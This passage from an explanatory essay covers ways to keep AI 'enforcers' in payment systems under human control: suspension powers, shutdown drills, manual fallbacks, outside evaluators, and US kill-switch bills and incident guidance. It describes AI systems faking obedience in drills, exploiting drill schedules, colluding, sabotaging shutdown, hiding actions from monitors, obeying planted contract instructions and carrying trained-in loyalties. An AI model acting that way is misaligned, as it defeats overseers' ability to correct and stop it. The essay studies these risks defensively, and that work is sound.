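Shulman discusses the most dangerous form of this dependence in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Like Forethought, he worries that AI soldiers and police could let a small group seize power without human cooperation. People who objected would have no army to appeal to, and if AI systems did most other work too, a general strike would achieve little.

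Shulman thinks countries need safeguards before they hand enforcement to AI systems. The systems would have to refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup, and rival political groups would need ways to confirm this for themselves. He is fairly hopeful that they could, because an AI system can be more transparent than a person and its makers can demonstrate how it works. But the groups could not rely on a single adviser to interpret the evidence. As he points out, someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that favors OpenAI.

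Control over everyone's money is a form of coercion, even though payment enforcers carry no weapons. The people who can suspend an enforcer could also abuse their power. A minister, for example, might suspend an honest enforcer for refusing a friend's firm. One compromise would let any one of several bodies, such as a court, a regulator or a legislative committee, suspend an enforcer for a day, so that an emergency order could be given quickly. A longer suspension or a replacement would need the agreement of at least two of them, which would make the power hard to misuse for long.

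### Making suspension affordable

The most useful step is probably to separate enforcement from operation. The enforcer would decide whether to allow a payment, and a different system, preferably from another supplier, would move the money. Officials could then remove the enforcer without changing the payment system. Card networks already do something similar when a bank's computers go down. The network approves or declines purchases on the bank's behalf, using limits the bank set in advance.

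Separation leaves open what happens to the orders that the enforcer would have judged. There would be far too many for people to review, so a manual fallback would have to be selective. Fixed programs could keep serving a list of hospitals, food distributors and water companies, while staff reviewed urgent exceptions and everyone else's large orders waited. If Larkfield had applied that week, it would have had to wait. If it was already renting its servers, the fallback would also need a rule for existing customers, or the agent would keep those servers during the suspension.

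Manual skills also fade, so staff who have not reviewed a payment for five years will be slow and make mistakes. The owner will be tempted to cut their jobs. Using the fallback is the only convincing way to find out whether it works.

#### Shutdown drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organization orders an agent to stop, then confirms that the agent has lost access to files, accounts and tools and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should get no access until they pass, and that organizations should drill them in groups, because agents that stop when alone may behave differently together. It also stresses that an order to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools. In a serious drill, people would withdraw the enforcer's credentials without asking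 it to cooperate.

A regime could begin by suspending the enforcer at one small bank for an hour, then for a whole day, and later at several banks at once. After that, a different thirtieth of the banks could switch to the fallback each day, so that every bank practiced once a month.

These drills would be better evidence of how much others depend on an enforcer than of whether it is obedient. A disloyal enforcer could stop when told to in every drill and resist only when it mattered, so good behavior during drills is weak evidence of loyalty. But whether hospitals can pay their suppliers for a day without the enforcer depends on the payment system, and the enforcer cannot fake that result by behaving well.

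Drills are also risky, because an agent that knew the schedule could send its orders to whichever bank was running on the weaker fallback that day. The regime would have to keep the dates secret and delay unusually large orders until the enforcer returned.

Suspension could also be the default. An expert interviewed by IT Brew recommends giving agents credentials that expire. If an enforcer's authority lapsed every week unless two officials renewed it, nobody would need the courage to switch it off. But the officials might start renewing it routinely, especially if a refusal would stop the economy. Expiring credentials therefore make sense only with a working fallback.

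### Outside evaluators and human sign-off

Someone has to give officials a reason to suspend an enforcer, and the company that made it has an interest in keeping quiet. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help. The staff of METR and Redwood who examined OpenAI's monitoring found gaps that no customer could have discovered. But OpenAI chose to let them in and could redact what they published. In this respect, AI evaluators are more like the old auditors in Gujarat than the new ones.

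Congress is considering a more formal system. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models disclose information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organizations check their work. Letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers would recreate the incentives that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Assigning verifiers at random would avoid this, though there may be too few qualified ones for random assignment to make much difference.

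People tend to expect too much of human sign-off, the oldest remedy. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a government workshop warned that failures of AI agents could unfold faster than people can respond.

Sign-off is more useful for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. People could approve every change to an enforcer's model, every purchase above a very high limit and every decision to end a suspension. A regime also needs a default for when nobody answers. It should refuse a purchase of 8,000 chips but let a hospital's payroll go through.

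#### Rules for groups of AI systems

Some researchers want to build such powers and limits into the environment where AI systems work. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training individual models is not enough, because agents that seem well behaved alone may gradually start colluding as they interact. They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitoring, rewards and sanctions would then make following the rules the best choice for each agent, whatever its private goals.

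For a bank, the graph might specify that the enforcer can refuse a payment but cannot move money, that a separate system keeps the log, and that two officials can remove the enforcer. Writing this down would expose some dangerous combinations of powers before anyone exploited them. But the paper is theoretical, and the incentives it describes work only if an agent expects the institution to survive long enough to apply them. Someone or something also has to run the monitors and impose the sanctions in the graph, and if AI systems did this, they would need to be checked too.

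### Replacing a suspended enforcer

If officials suspend the enforcer that approved Larkfield, they could restore an earlier version. This is fast but risky, because that version may have the same fault. Buying another enforcer from the same company carries the same risk. One from a new supplier is less likely to share the fault, though the supplier may have trained its model on the old one's output. It is safest to choose a replacement before anyone needs it, while officials can still run it alongside the current enforcer and investigate cases where their decisions differ.

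The old enforcer should have no part in choosing or testing its successor. That includes writing the tests and preparing the training data, even though it would be the natural choice for that work because it has the most information about a bank's payments.

Official US guidance now covers part of this process. In October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their authority. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the practices. After an incident, an operator should preserve the model and the logs, have humans verify the main facts, and cross-check those facts with models from a different family. The operator should also shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents.

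Before restarting the system, the operator should rebuild it from a verified version and replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The guidance also warns against retraining a model in ways that make future misconduct harder to detect. If a bank punished its enforcer for every suspicious approval that auditors found, the enforcer might learn to write approvals that looked less suspicious.

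The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. Stopping everything is a sensible response for an AI laboratory, but a payment network would need the fallback in place first.

### What law and official guidance require

As of late November 2026, no US federal law gave officials a general power to shut down a dangerous AI system. The main proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order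 developers to use it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. IT Brew mentions a separate Senate bill from September that proposes an "emergency button".

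The House bill would allow a range of orders in proportion to the danger, from blocking particular accounts or reducing a system's computing power to a full shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The developer would carry out the order, and officials could verify it through audits and inspections. An order could follow if a system sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal that its developer had not intended, or if unintended behavior caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which is the closest the bill comes to addressing the disruption caused by suspension.

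Some AI enforcers would fall under these rules, but many would not. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A bank that built an enforcer for its own use would be exempt, as would the maker of a small, cheap one, even if every bank in the country used it. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, by which time Larkfield would have used half its chip-hours. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and so might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it.

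The October guidance has a different gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions against their operator's limits, and it doesn't count an action as uninstructed if an adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes two of the main ways a denial regime could lose control of an enforcer. The enforcer might follow a sentence planted in Larkfield's contract, or it might carry a loyalty that someone had trained into it.

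TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticizes the guidance from the perspective of companies attacked by other people's agents. Its author, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, notes that the list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. His firm sells security services, but the omission matters regardless, because the systems that issue those credentials keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write. Those logs could be one of the better independent records of what an enforcer has done. He also reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

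Earlier guidance applies more directly to banks and power companies. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised operators of critical infrastructure to introduce AI agents gradually, with human oversight and clear accountability. Gradual introduction would help operators keep a working fallback. NIST also plans further work on who is responsible for what when an incident involves developers, deployers and users, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

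None of these American bills or guidelines would require a payment network to prove that it could run for a day with its AI enforcer switched off, or say who should choose and pay that enforcer. European law comes closer on the first point. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have tested plans for leaving a technology supplier that supports their critical functions. The requirement is meant for suppliers that go bankrupt, suffer an outage or provide poor service. A bank could also use such a plan to remove a disloyal enforcer, if the enforcer had not helped to write it.
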